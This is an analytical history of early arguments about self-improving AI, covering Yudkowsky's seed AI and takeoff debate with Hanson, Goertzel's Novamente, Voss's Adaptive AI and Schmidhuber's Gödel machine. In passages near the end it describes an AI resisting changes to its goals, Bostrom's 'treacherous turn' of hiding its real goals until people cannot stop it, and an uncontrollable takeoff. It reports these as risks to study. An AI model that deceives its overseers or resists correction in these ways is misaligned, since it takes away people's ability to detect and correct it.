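Yudkowsky's third scale measured whether improvements led to further improvements. An AI with a few rigid routines soon runs out of improvements they can make. One that searches for improvements can find more by using more computing power, but each further gain takes much more than the last. A more capable AI would always see many possible small improvements, but only the programmers could make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. In the last stage he described, some of the AI's own changes would also make it intelligent enough to do so.

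By 2002, Yudkowsky no longer treated the self-optimizing compiler as central. He called optimizing compilers "an obvious step but a tiny one", because they make programs faster without organising them better. He also expected people to dominate the early stages so thoroughly that the AI's work on itself would at first serve mainly to measure progress.

### The case for starting early

Yudkowsky's most general argument is that any intelligence, however slight, is a tool for building more. If part of the AI can already reason a little, programmers should let it help with the other parts. But the argument leaves out the effort needed to make the AI able to help. Yudkowsky himself says that the AI's help does not significantly speed up the work in the second epoch, so a project might do better to spend the same effort on the base system. The argument is strongest if early practice at self-modification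 teaches the builders or the AI something they will need later.

He also contrasted an AI project with evolution. Evolution could not use intelligence to build the brain, because most of the brain existed before general intelligence did. It also cannot plan several changes at once. The genetic code uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare word to a new amino acid might be useful, but it would ruin existing genes unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes. A mind developed by intelligent designers, who could also use the mind's own intelligence as it grew, could have a very different structure from a human one.

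This is a good reason to think that AI need not repeat the history of the brain, but a weaker reason for early self-modification, because the programmers are already intelligent designers. Yudkowsky still has to show that a primitive AI can add something to their work.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could read its own program, watch it run and change it, whereas people can think about their thoughts but cannot inspect or rearrange their neurons. The AI's builders could organise the program to make this easier. The AI could also use additional hardware. He estimated that the prefrontal cortex took five million years to grow sixfold before modern humans, while computing power, doubling every 18 months, would do so in 3.9 years.

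But an AI that can access its own code doesn't necessarily understand it. EURISKO had access to all of its own code, and its changes mostly introduced bugs. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* also questions one of the advantages that Yudkowsky attributed to computers, their freedom from boredom. It argues that any intelligent mind will probably be able to get bored, and will build a machine to do repetitive work, as people already do. If so, people with good tools can have some of the same advantage without a self-modifying AI.

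Another argument is that a design not made for self-modification may be hard to convert later. Thórisson and colleagues applied it to architectures in general, but Yudkowsky made it most plainly about goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he recommended that an AI derive all its goals from one unified system. Programmers could later turn parts of such a system into independent drives, but the reverse "would be a lot harder". For the rest of the AI, his 1999 plan had relied on conversion, because Aicore would start with shortcuts that later versions would remove. The argument therefore supports committing early to a suitable goal system more clearly than it supports early self-modification.

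### The Extropians exchange of September 1998

Yudkowsky began *Coding a Transhuman AI* to answer the philosopher Max More, who was sure that people would eventually create human-level AI but doubted that it would immediately lead to drastically superhuman AI. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) sent the Extropians list extracts from his reply about an hour after announcing the document.

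The full reply is in Yudkowsky (1998), *Singularity Analysis*. He related three quantities:

- power, the computing resources available to the AI
- efficiency, which determines how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power
- intelligence, which depends on the other two and lets the AI improve its efficiency by rewriting its code

If the AI becomes slightly more intelligent, it may find a way to use its hardware more efficiently, which makes it more intelligent again. If *i* stands for intelligence and *e* for efficiency, the slope *de/di* is the efficiency gained for each small gain in intelligence. When the slope is close to zero, the process stops at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. At the "Transcend Point", each gain in intelligence leads to another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going.

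Let the feedback multiplier, *r*, be the number of further units of improvement that a system finds because of each unit already gained. If *r* stays at 0.5, a first gain of 8 units leads to gains of 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the total never exceeds 16. If *r* stays at 1 or more, the gains don't shrink.

Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would improve in a series of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only when people changed it or gave it more power. He expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, the way the whole program fits together. An AI could only improve existing procedures until it understood its own architecture and could then design new abilities. He saw a precedent in EURISKO, which had stalled because it could not program new subjects for itself. He guessed that once an AI got past this bottleneck, while still below human level, it would quickly pass human intelligence.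 He also guessed that this was the last bottleneck, but said he did not hold that guess strongly.

Yudkowsky's first answer to More was that an AI with all human abilities would already be superhuman. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with the chess computer Deep Blue. When Kasparov wondered how to get a queen to a certain square, Deep Blue would examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI that combined human reasoning with a codic cortex would have a similar advantage in programming.

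Yudkowsky granted that More could be right about a stall. All people have roughly similar intelligence, and perhaps minds of every kind get stuck at that level. But genes direct the brain's wiring through a process much simpler than human intelligence, so a limit on that process would be little evidence of a limit on an AI that redesigns itself.

Hardware could also change the result. If a crude seed AI needed a hundred times the power of a human brain, then once it became as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence would need only 1% of its hardware, leaving the rest free. If programmers made it very efficient from the start, it would have little hardware to spare and might stay at human level through two or three doublings of computing power, though Yudkowsky thought it could remain there for ten years at most.

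The economist Robin Hanson asked what the forecast rested on, if not a comparison with other cases in which intelligence had grown. He drew three lessons from those cases. People find the easy improvements first, which offsets the benefit of becoming cleverer. Whole economies improve together, rather than one creature improving itself. Most growth comes from many small improvements, because easy large ones are rare. He asked why a lone seed AI should find a long series of easy large improvements.

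In his first reply, Yudkowsky said that he was reasoning from a model of a particular design, and that nothing in nature improves itself as a seed AI would. He saw long periods of stability and sudden leaps in evolution, and a few large successes among many failures in AI research, even without the positive feedback of self-improvement. He expected that feedback to make the leaps sharper.

Hanson answered that if half a dozen large insights explained most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He added that Lenat, after EURISKO, had concluded that further progress depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge.

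Yudkowsky wrote down five AI insights in about a sentence each, including EURISKO's use of heuristics on heuristics. But he compared such insights to general relativity, which can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand. This comparison concedes part of Hanson's point, since an insight that takes years to understand depends on much other knowledge. Yudkowsky also thought Lenat had drawn the wrong lesson, because Cyc had failed to reach its major goals.

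Hanson also argued that cultures improve themselves by changing what adults teach the young, and that history shows sudden changes in the rate of growth but not sudden jumps in the level reached. Yudkowsky replied with an equation, *y′ = P(y)*, where *y* is the AI's intelligence, *y′* is how fast it grows, and *P* is the progress that a given improver makes. For people the equation would be *y′ = P(evolution)*, because the improver, evolution, is separate from the intelligence it improves. He said he would bet all his possessions that a real AI would not follow the equation, but he used it to show why comparisons with human history could mislead.

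Yudkowsky was right that feedback makes such comparisons uncertain, but his argument does not show that jumps will be sharp. An AI's *r* might stay slightly below 1 for a long time or, as Hanson's first lesson suggests, fall gradually as the AI used up the easy improvements. Even an *r* above 1 does not determine how long each round takes, and Yudkowsky allowed that a snap might be slow enough for people to watch. He and Hanson debated this question at greater length in 2008.

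### Safeguards before self-improvement gathers speed

In 1998 Yudkowsky opposed giving an AI any basic built-in rules. He thought that a rule the AI could not have reached by pure logic was a form of coercion that would drive it insane. He would allow a provisional goal, but not an absolute one. A related instruction was never to let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals enter the AI. In *AI Prime Directive*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick (1998) called this instruction silly and said it showed "a touching faith in human powers of understanding and consistency".

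By June 2001 Yudkowsky believed that the AI's goals required careful design from the start. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses how to produce an AI that benefits people, doesn't harm them, and stays that way however intelligent it becomes. As in his message on milestones that year, he planned for a takeoff that began before the AI had general intelligence. He did this as a safety margin, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry ten times the expected traffic. In such a takeoff, the AI might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, and people might have no chance to intervene.

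Yudkowsky tied particular safeguards to what the AI could do:

- Before the AI could resist changes to its goals, it should treat those goals as uncertain. It should regard what the programmers tell it as evidence about the correct ones.
- Before it could seriously question where its goals came from, it should understand that people had written its code and might have made mistakes. It could then accept that the design of its goal system might be wrong, as well as individual goals.
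- Before it had any real general intelligence, it should have at least an outline of the principles behind its programmers' moral judgments, so that it could recognise when they had reasoned badly.

Yudkowsky recommended that commercial projects that might eventually lead to superhuman AI add each structural safeguard one step before it became necessary. He recommended that the Singularity Institute, which meant to build a seed AI, work two or more steps ahead.

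Yudkowsky thought that Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk when he first switched on EURISKO. Nobody knew then that such a program could not take off, and nothing in its design would have guided it if it had. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, by contrast, took seriously a chance, reportedly three in a million, that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and wrote a paper to show that it could not.

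The safeguards might fail if an AI took off too early. Yudkowsky was not sure that any programming or training could give a sufficiently stupid system goals that would survive the change. An infant AI could have instructions to look for more information and do nothing hasty if its intelligence suddenly rose, but he thought nobody could guarantee anything about a system that lacked real understanding. A year later, in *Levels of Organization*, he allowed that a system incapable of deliberation might in theory bootstrap itself to intelligence, as evolution had. He found this disturbing because he could not think of a way to give such a system human morals.

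Yudkowsky's safety argument therefore favours designing the goal system early but delaying rapid self-improvement until the AI can understand its goals. Recommending that delay brings him close to the late view, although the two camps had different reasons for it.

### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky abandoned most of *The Plan to Singularity* within about two years. In a note added after he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he described much of it as obsolete. He now thought that an AI industry might be unnecessary, no longer planned to develop the AI as open source, and had reduced the long technological timeline to three stages of a seed AI that a private team would build. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought a project might need fewer resources than he had expected. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

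By 2001, Yudkowsky no longer opposed built-in goals. In 1999 he had written that he certainly wasn't worried about seed AI becoming a nemesis of humanity, but two years later he was writing about how to prevent it from becoming one.

*Levels of Organization* ends with Yudkowsky's plan to test the theory by trying to build a mind as soon as the institute found funding. He later wrote on his website that he no longer considered the theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still thought it was a decent hypothesis about how human general intelligence evolved. This left him without an account of the primitive mind that had to come first, and he had estimated that building it was most of the work.

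## Goertzel's Novamente and Voss's Adaptive AI: teaching first, rewriting later

While Yudkowsky was working out what a seed AI would need, Goertzel and Voss each led a small company trying to build an artificial mind. Both planned to give a machine some learning processes, teach it, and let it redesign itself once it understood enough to do so. Goertzel settled on this order partly because an experiment had failed.

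### Two systems before Novamente

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, described Novamente as the third program based on Goertzel's "psynet model" of mind. In this model, a mind is the set of patterns in a brain or computer. Patterns that help the system reach its goals get more of its attention, and they mutate and combine to form new ones. Over time, the patterns should settle into larger structures, including a rough image of the whole system, which serves as its self.

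Goertzel gave his first program, Antimagicians (1994), very few built-in structures and expected the rest of a mind to emerge from experience. This did not happen, so he decided to engineer more of the mind in advance, as a "seed" from which the system could organise itself.

The failure is evidence against starting from almost nothing. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's approach, because he wanted programmers to build a crude version of every necessary part first. The cause of the failure is also uncertain, since the program may have needed more structure or only a far faster computer than those of 1994.

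The second program, Webmind, lasted from 1996 to 2001 and had 45 researchers in its later years. It was a large Java system whose software objects corresponded closely to the elements of the psynet model. Parts of it worked for financial prediction and information retrieval, but translating the theory so directly into software made the system very inefficient.

Novamente, which followed in 2001, no longer had the close correspondence. Its programmers wrote processes that computers could run efficiently, and they expected the patterns of the psynet model to arise from these processes working together. Goertzel had already tried one system with too little structure and another whose structure was too inefficient to run, which helps explain why he put the base system ahead of self-modification.

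### What teaching was supposed to add

About two thirds of Novamente's design came from existing AI methods, such as logical inference and genetic programming. These methods all worked on one shared store of nodes and links. A node might stand for New York, with links to related ideas. Each node or link carried a probability, a measure of the evidence behind it, and values that determined how much processor time it received. Some nodes and links also formed schemata, small programs the system could run. Novamente could therefore apply the same learning processes to its own procedures as to its knowledge of the world.

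Goertzel and Pennachin did not think these processes would produce general intelligence by themselves. They compared a new Novamente to a human infant, who needs other people to become fully intelligent. The new system would have the means to reason but not the skill to direct its reasoning in different situations.

An inference process can take a vast number of next steps. The steps that help in following a conversation differ from those that help in finding an intruder on a computer network, so Novamente would need to learn a control schema, a procedure for choosing steps, for each kind of problem. Turing had suggested something similar for his reasoning machine.

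Through contact with people, Novamente was also supposed to get better at learning control schemata. That would already be a mild form of recursive self-improvement, well before the system touched its source code. The planned order was:

1. Programmers build and tune the learning processes. They give the system general goals but leave it to learn its own control schemata.
2. People teach the system. In a program called ShapeWorld, a teacher and Novamente would draw shapes on a panel and talk about them. In EDEN, a virtual world, Novamente would control simulated characters that met characters controlled by people. It would also answer people's questions about real data.
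3. Novamente learns control schemata and so begins to change how it thinks.
4. Novamente studies its own source code and works out how to make itself more intelligent.

Goertzel and Pennachin saw no basic obstacle to the last step, because source code is a formal object that Novamente could represent and reason about like any other. They saw an "appealing exponential logic" in it, since a more intelligent system would be better at improving itself. But they thought this step was some distance in the future and warned that nobody could foresee what problems might arise.

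In 2002, Goertzel expected self-modification to become more powerful in Novamente's later stages. Changes to its ways of thinking would become much more significant once it was learning schemata on a large scale, and "truly overpowering" once it could rewrite its source code and turn itself into something entirely different.

In Novamente's commercial applications to biological data, engineers supplied the control schemata and skipped the teaching on which the whole plan depended. Goertzel and Pennachin acknowledged that supplying the schemata was easier but kept the system far below its potential.

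### The argument for waiting

Goertzel argued in 2002 that self-modification requires a metaprogram that can find better programs without exhaustive search, and a current program good enough to produce useful data. The plan for Novamente could meet both conditions by using schema learning guided by inference instead of exhaustive search, and by teaching the current program until it produces useful data.

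The second condition matters because a search needs some signal to follow. If the current program and every small variation on it fail all of a hundred test problems, the metaprogram has no basis for choosing one variation over another. But if the current program solves 30 problems and a variation solves 33, the difference is some evidence of which changes help.

Goertzel and Pennachin also had a theoretical reason to expect difficulty. They called a system fully generally intelligent at complexity *N* if it could achieve any goal of complexity *N* in any environment of complexity *N*. People can do this only when *N* is small. They handle much more complex problems, such as seeing, with specialised machinery in the brain.

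Goertzel and Pennachin thought that existing methods such as genetic programming could already provide full generality at small *N*. The hard part was building a system that could support many specialised abilities and combine them with its general ability. The source code of a whole mind is very complex, so a system with only small-*N* generality would probably make little progress on it.

This reasoning could also support Yudkowsky's position. If specialised machinery makes complex problems manageable, builders could give an AI machinery specialised for code, as he proposed with the codic cortex. Goertzel's theory explains why a primitive system would need such help, but it doesn't show that the system must learn conversation and common sense before programming.

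### Voss's small core

In his chapter for the collection that Goertzel and Pennachin edited, Voss defined general intelligence by a system's ability to acquire knowledge and skills, however little of either it started with. He therefore wanted to program a small core of abilities and let the system acquire the rest. The core would recognise and relate patterns, learn actions, respond to feedback about its goals, and adjust its own settings.

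Voss called this approach "seed AI". He used the term more loosely than Yudkowsky, because most of the growth he described was ordinary learning. He divided the system's self-improvement into two phases:

- In the first, the system uses the basic skills its programmers have coded to acquire a large amount of specific knowledge.
- In the second, it has become intelligent enough, and understands its own design well enough, to improve that design deliberately.

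The first phase requires no changes to the program. Voss presented this as a commercial advantage, since customers could teach the system new work without paying programmers. The system could still monitor its internal state from the beginning and alter settings such as its learning rate or its tolerance for noisy data. Thórisson and colleagues would not count this as self-programming, because it only adjusts parameters.

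Voss planned to test his prototype in simple simulated worlds. In one test, it would act as a security monitor, learning what a building normally looks like by watching it and learning to recognise minor disturbances from examples. Anything else would set off the highest alarm. The prototype would usually scan the scene in low detail and would have to learn to look more closely when something was wrong. In other tests, it would name at least a hundred objects for a user and explore a maze full of moving obstacles.

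Voss acknowledged that other programs had done such things many times, but he wanted to show that one system could learn them all without task-specific programming. Success would have supported his claim about learning but would have shown little about whether the system could later redesign itself.

Voss put off language and formal logic until the system could form concepts as well as a higher primate or a young child. He believed that human thought needs only modest structural additions to an animal mind, so he regarded working on these abilities sooner as "a costly sideshow". This made it impossible for the system to rewrite itself early on, because a machine without language or logic cannot read its own program.

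Voss nevertheless wanted to prepare for the second phase. The advantages he listed for an artificial mind over a copy of the brain included giving the AI its own design specifications and making it easier for the AI to understand and improve itself. He and Yudkowsky both wanted to design for self-modification from the start, but Voss would leave the ability unused for much longer.

Voss's case against artificial evolution also applies to early self-modification. No known function measures general intelligence on a single scale, so he saw no way to specify what evolution should optimise. A primitive AI that rewrites itself has the same difficulty, because it must judge whether each change has made it more intelligent. A system with human teachers can at least use their reactions to help it judge.

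Voss and Goertzel disagreed about the base system. Voss and Shane Legg, then at Adaptive AI, wrote in a part of the chapter that Novamente was probably the project closest to theirs in seeking general intelligence. But they objected that it relied on hand-coded high-level reasoning. They argued that the symbols in such a system might get their meaning from its designers instead of its own experience, and that it might fail in situations the designers had not expected.

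If Voss and Legg were right, teaching alone might not fix Novamente, and the system might have to rewrite its reasoning code sooner than Goertzel planned. The failure of Antimagicians suggests that Voss faced the opposite danger, because a small core may leave too much to emerge by itself. The view that self-modification must wait for a capable system leaves open how much of that system people must design.

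### Whether a machine toddler could rewrite itself

In a 2010 online comment, Goertzel wrote that the first human-level AIs would not massively increase their own intelligence because "they won't be smart enough to do that". He said that every AI researcher he knew could see this. In his experience, only people associated with the Singularity Institute thought that a "toddler-level" AI had a meaningful chance of modifying itself into a superintelligence.

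Goertzel was more careful in his blog post of October 2010. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely until an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person. He expected AI to approach that level somewhat gradually. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2001 that a takeoff would probably begin well before an AI equalled a human. By 2010, then, the dispute was about a fairly definite range of ability, from a weak but recognisably humanlike mind up to a gifted adult.

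Critics accused Goertzel of generalising from human beings. One replied that toddlers do modify themselves into adults, using biological brains. Another, who otherwise agreed, pointed out that this confuses growth with self-modification. A child's brain develops without the child understanding its structure or deciding how to improve it.

A better objection is that "toddler-level" is a misleading description of a machine. An AI might match a toddler by some measures and far exceed adults by others. Its source code would be easier to read than a brain, and some programs could already do things with code that people could not. A machine with a small child's understanding of the world might therefore be an expert programmer.

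Goertzel's own plans allowed for such uneven minds. He wanted to build an AI toddler first, and thought one way to go further was to combine it with specialised programs that performed particular tasks far better than people. If one of these tasks were programming, the toddler's general ability would be a poor guide to how well it could modify itself.

Still, the objection holds only if the machine has the right kind of skill. An optimizing compiler is better than most people at speeding up code, but it cannot invent a new way of thinking. To start a takeoff, a machine toddler would have to judge which changes to its program would make it more intelligent, as well as write the code for them. Goertzel had not shown that this judgement depends on adult general intelligence, but his critics had not shown that programming skill would supply it either.

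### A machine that can do AI research

Goertzel returned to the question the next year in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), an essay he wrote with the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. They named one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion, which is an artificial general intelligence smart enough to understand its own design.

Reaching an ordinary human level might not be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel imagined an AI that could do any household job but could not work in an AI laboratory. Such a machine would not start one, because progress would still depend on how deeply and quickly people could think. They said the explosion would begin when a well-qualified AI "turns up for work" as an AI researcher.

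This conclusion rests partly on their definition of the "first real AGI" as a system that could compete with the best human minds. They also set aside how people would build one, so their condition doesn't rule out a weaker AI that speeds up its own development while people do most of the work. Yudkowsky had described much the same arrangement in his early epochs.

Hall had also noted that understanding its own design might not let an AI improve indefinitely, but Loosemore and Goertzel's argument did not require indefinite improvement. They were mainly interested in a rise from human-level intelligence to 100 or 1,000 times that level, "very loosely speaking", since no precise measure extends so far beyond people. If an AI at 1,000 times the human level differed from people only in speed, it might go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

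They thought an AI could become more intelligent either by acquiring better mechanisms of thought or by running faster. They considered speed the more reliable route, and moving to faster hardware probably the quickest. But running the same program on faster hardware doesn't change the procedures it uses to think, so the first part of an intelligence explosion might involve little self-modification, even if it began with an AI that was capable of it.

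Hardware would also affect how much time people had to respond. If the first such AI needed an unusual and expensive supercomputer, and its owners moved slowly, its intelligence might take five years to double. If it ran open-source software on ordinary machines, the first doubling might take two months. Physical experiments could slow progress further, because some take a fixed amount of time however intelligent the experimenter is.

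### Studying weak systems first

If self-rewriting becomes important only when an AI can do advanced research, people can build and observe many weaker systems first. In his 2010 post, Goertzel proposed starting with artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and household robots. Researchers would study how these systems think and treat people, and use the results to develop a theory of machine intelligence and ethics.

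Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead with an AI capable of a hard takeoff or stop because of the risk. It might also build what Goertzel called an "AGI Nanny", a system to watch over people and protect them from dangerous technologies. His main point was that people would decide with far better knowledge than they had in 2010.

Goertzel doubted that a mathematical proof could give them the same assurance before they built anything. Such a proof would depend on current physics being correct and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power to be practical.

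Goertzel accepted the plan's risks. He worried more about malicious people using early AIs for destruction than about a sudden takeoff, and he noted that such people might also hurry to build a superhuman system. Some of his readers thought even a small risk was too great. One argued that a 0.1% chance of killing 6 billion people was equivalent to the certain death of 6 million. Another reader replied that about 50 million people die every year, so an AI that could prevent half of those deaths would still do more good than harm.

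Neither calculation settles whether to study weak systems first. The first leaves out the lives that AI might save, and the second leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Both also take the probability of disaster as given, but Goertzel's plan was meant to help people estimate and reduce it.

The plan also requires enough time for study, most of it before AI reaches the human level. Goertzel (2015) reviewed books including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a paper of the same name. He agreed with Bostrom that the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman AI would more likely be years than decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a general technological transformation in 2045. Goertzel expected the gap to be significantly shorter than those 16 years.

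A more serious objection is that good behaviour in a weak system may not last. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues its real goals once they cannot. Goertzel proposed an alternative, the "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them by acting clumsily before it learns to hide them. If he is right, studying early systems will expose many dangerous ones. Which of these happens depends on how long an AI remains bad at deceiving people, and on whether they recognise its mistakes as signs of bad values.

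An AI could also pass every test without deceiving anyone. Suppose its goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. While it is weak, making people happy may be the best way to do that, so it is sincerely helpful. Much later, it may find that it can produce far more smiles by replacing people with machines. Researchers who had studied only its early behaviour would have had no deception to detect.

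Self-modification adds another problem, since an AI might change its goals along with its code. Goertzel and Pennachin recognised that the goals of an intelligent system may drift over time. Goertzel later explored the subject mathematically and tentatively concluded that an extremely powerful mind, after many rounds of self-modification, might keep roughly the same goals from one round to the next. But he thought the process would probably start with AIs that had humanlike goals, and he knew of no reason to rule out radical drift in those.

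This weakens the case for studying taught systems and postponing all rewriting. Testing an AI whose code stays fixed can show how it behaves now, but gives little evidence of how rewriting that code would affect its goals. To learn that, researchers would have to let weak systems make limited changes to themselves while people can still inspect and reverse the results. Safety can therefore be a reason to begin some self-modification early, though not to rely on it as the route to general intelligence.

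### What became of the projects

In 2008, the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and Goertzel's company provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source successor to Novamente that began with some of its code. Goertzel became the institute's director of research, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship faded after the institute changed its leadership.

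According to Goertzel, by 2010 the institute's research group was not trying to build practical general AI because it believed such work was too dangerous without a provably safe design. The best-known advocates of early self-modification had therefore stopped trying to build a system that could have tested their view.

Work on OpenCog continued, but its individual components were more useful than the whole system. Companies had used its program-learning component on biological data and in work on electrical grids. Another component translated English sentences into logical relationships. OpenCog also controlled a virtual dog that learned by imitation and reward, and a small humanoid robot that could move around indoors and answer simple questions.

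Goertzel estimated in 2010 that the project had implemented about 40% of its design. The team had built much of that because it suited paying customers, and he did not expect 40% of a mind to provide 40% of its abilities. He thought 33 people could build an AI toddler in about five years, at a cost of $25 million in the United States, but the project looked able to pay only a handful of full-time staff for the next two years. The system was still far from the stage at which it was supposed to study and rewrite its own source code. Goertzel and his colleagues later began a new version, OpenCog Hyperon.

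Voss's project was also in its first phase when his chapter appeared. The prototype ran on one ordinary PC and could process several complex patterns per second, drawing on hundreds of thousands of stored features. He expected to need very substantial resources to reach human-level storage and processing. He later turned to commercial conversation systems, first at SmartAction, which automated telephone calls for businesses, and then at Aigo.ai.

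Neither project tested whether rewriting works better after teaching, because neither produced the capable system that was supposed to do the rewriting. Their difficulties support the view, shared by Goertzel, Voss and Yudkowsky, that most of the work is in building the base system. Because money was short, it is hard to tell how much of the delay the designs themselves caused.

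## Schmidhuber's Gödel machine: self-rewriting allowed only by proof

The book in which Voss set out his small core also had a chapter on the Gödel machine, which could start rewriting itself at once, without a teacher. Its designer, Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine may rewrite any part of its program, including the part that looks for improvements, but it must first prove that the rewrite will be useful.

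In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) left nothing fixed in order to address a limitation of earlier universal problem solvers. Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter had designed solvers that are as fast as possible apart from a slowdown that does not depend on the size of the problem. Schmidhuber pointed out that this slowdown is typically far greater than a factor of 10^1000, and that the solvers can never reduce it because their search procedures cannot change.

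### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine starts with four things:

1. **A problem solver.** This part acts in the world. It can be any existing learning program, however poor.
2. **A utility function.** This defines what the machine should maximise, usually its expected total reward over the rest of its life.
3. **Axioms.** These are statements that the machine takes as true. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware's memory, what actions cost, what earns reward, and whatever people know about the environment. They also describe the machine's own starting program. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
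4. **A proof searcher.** This runs alongside the problem solver and looks for rewrites that the machine can prove to be useful.

The searcher tries out many small programs, which Schmidhuber called proof techniques. A proof technique can extend a proof only in a few permitted ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, so it cannot slip in an invalid step. It can also write a "switch program" that would carry out a proposed rewrite. The machine runs the switch program only when the proof ends in a "target theorem":

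**u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)**

Here *u* is the expected total reward from time *t₁* to the end of the machine's life at time *T*:

**u = E[r(t₁) + r(t₁ + 1) + … + r(T)]**

The reward at step *t* is *r(t)*, and *E* is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The time *t₁* is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes a moment. If the machine does not switch, its present program keeps running and searching for other rewrites. The machine must therefore prove that making this change now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

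The switch program can change one subroutine or replace all of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber expected most rewrites to be modest, such as giving the searcher a different share of the computer's time. But if the best way to earn reward were to press a lever forever, the machine might delete most of its software.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal", because the value of not switching already accounts for any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those were worth more than switching now, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it from sound axioms.

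The theorem also covers later rewrites, because the value of switching depends on everything the new program will do, including how it will modify itself. The machine therefore doesn't need one procedure for improving itself, another for improving that procedure, and so on.

The same rule protects the machine's goals. The machine may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the current one. This guards against the goal drift that Goertzel could not rule out, but it doesn't help if people chose the wrong utility function to begin with.

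A rewrite is "globally optimal" in Schmidhuber's sense if switching to it is better than waiting for the current searcher to find something else, so it need not be the best program possible. If the searcher is so slow that it would probably never find anything better, even a mediocre rewrite can qualify.

The guarantee also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that they are consistent. If they contradicted one another, the machine could prove anything, including that a ruinous rewrite is useful. Even consistent axioms can be wrong about the world, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite would help.

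The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will improve quickly, or at all. The machine ignores any useful change that it cannot prove useful within its limits of time and memory. Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because people often try changes that they cannot prove beneficial and keep the ones that give good results.

Schmidhuber had earlier built systems that worked this way. In his "success-story algorithm", a learner modified its own way of learning and from time to time undid changes that had not been followed by a lasting rise in its rate of reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the earlier learners had been run and had solved a complex task. The coding agents of the 2020s also rely on tests instead of proofs.

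### One rewrite within reach of proof and one beyond it

Suppose a Gödel machine has a million steps left and earns a point for each correct answer. Its problem solver needs 100 steps per answer, so at that rate the machine would earn 10,000 points. The searcher finds a routine that needs only 50 steps per answer, and installing it takes 1,000 steps. With the new routine, the machine would earn 999,000 ÷ 50 = 19,980 points.

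Before making the change, the machine must prove that the new routine always gives the same answers as the old one and never takes more than 50 steps. It can derive both facts from the code and the description of the hardware. It must also prove that waiting for another rewrite would not be better, which is simple if it can prove there is no time to find one. Such a proof requires no general intelligence and very little knowledge of the world.

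Suppose another machine will run forever, answering whether given strings of symbols are valid proofs, from its own axioms, that 0 = 1. Its utility function ranks never giving a wrong answer first and speed second. The machine checks each string line by line. A rewrite that always answers "no" would be much faster and, if the axioms are consistent, always right.

The machine can never make this change, because it would first have to prove that "no" is always right. That proof would also show that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The machine will therefore keep checking strings forever, although someone outside it may have good reason to think this a waste of time.

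Most real improvements fall between these cases. EURISKO found that the best design in its wargame was usually near an extreme but not at it. To adopt such a rule, a Gödel machine would have to prove something about contests it has not yet entered. It could use test results in the proof, because Schmidhuber's design lets it record what it observes in its own memory as theorems. But it would also need axioms connecting past results to future ones, and people would have to know enough about the environment to write them.

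### How much intelligence the searcher needs

In theory, the Gödel machine is the best case for the early view. It can modify itself from the start, even if its first problem solver is almost useless, and it needs no teacher or knowledge of language.

The difficulty is the time needed to find the first useful proof. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof techniques in proportion to their probability, and each additional instruction makes a technique less probable. If there are ten equally likely instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long, its probability is 1 in 10^20. If that technique needs a million steps to produce its proof, the search could take about 10^26 steps, or more than three billion years at a billion steps a second.

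Schmidhuber's theorem about the searcher leaves out this factor of 10^20 because the factor stays the same however hard the proof is. He hoped that an early rewrite would reduce such delays. After a first success, the searcher could also spend half its time on techniques that build on the one that worked. In terms of the feedback multiplier, *r*, one proof might make the next much easier to find, but the machine has to find the first one without this help.

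Goertzel had objected to exhaustive search for much the same reason. Schmidhuber's searcher improves on listing every proof in order of length, because a short technique can generate a very long proof, but the searcher still starts with almost no information about where to look. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems builders should add as axioms so that the searcher does not have to prove them. Supplying that knowledge would be part of building a capable base system.

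Michael Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, regards the proof searcher as the hard part and the problem solver as little more than a starting point. He reasons that if a Gödel machine could solve general intelligence, creating one must be as hard as creating general intelligence. This is too strong as a claim about the design on paper, since anyone can write down a Gödel machine without making it fast. But it is a fair objection to the hope that a practical Gödel machine would be an easier route to general intelligence.

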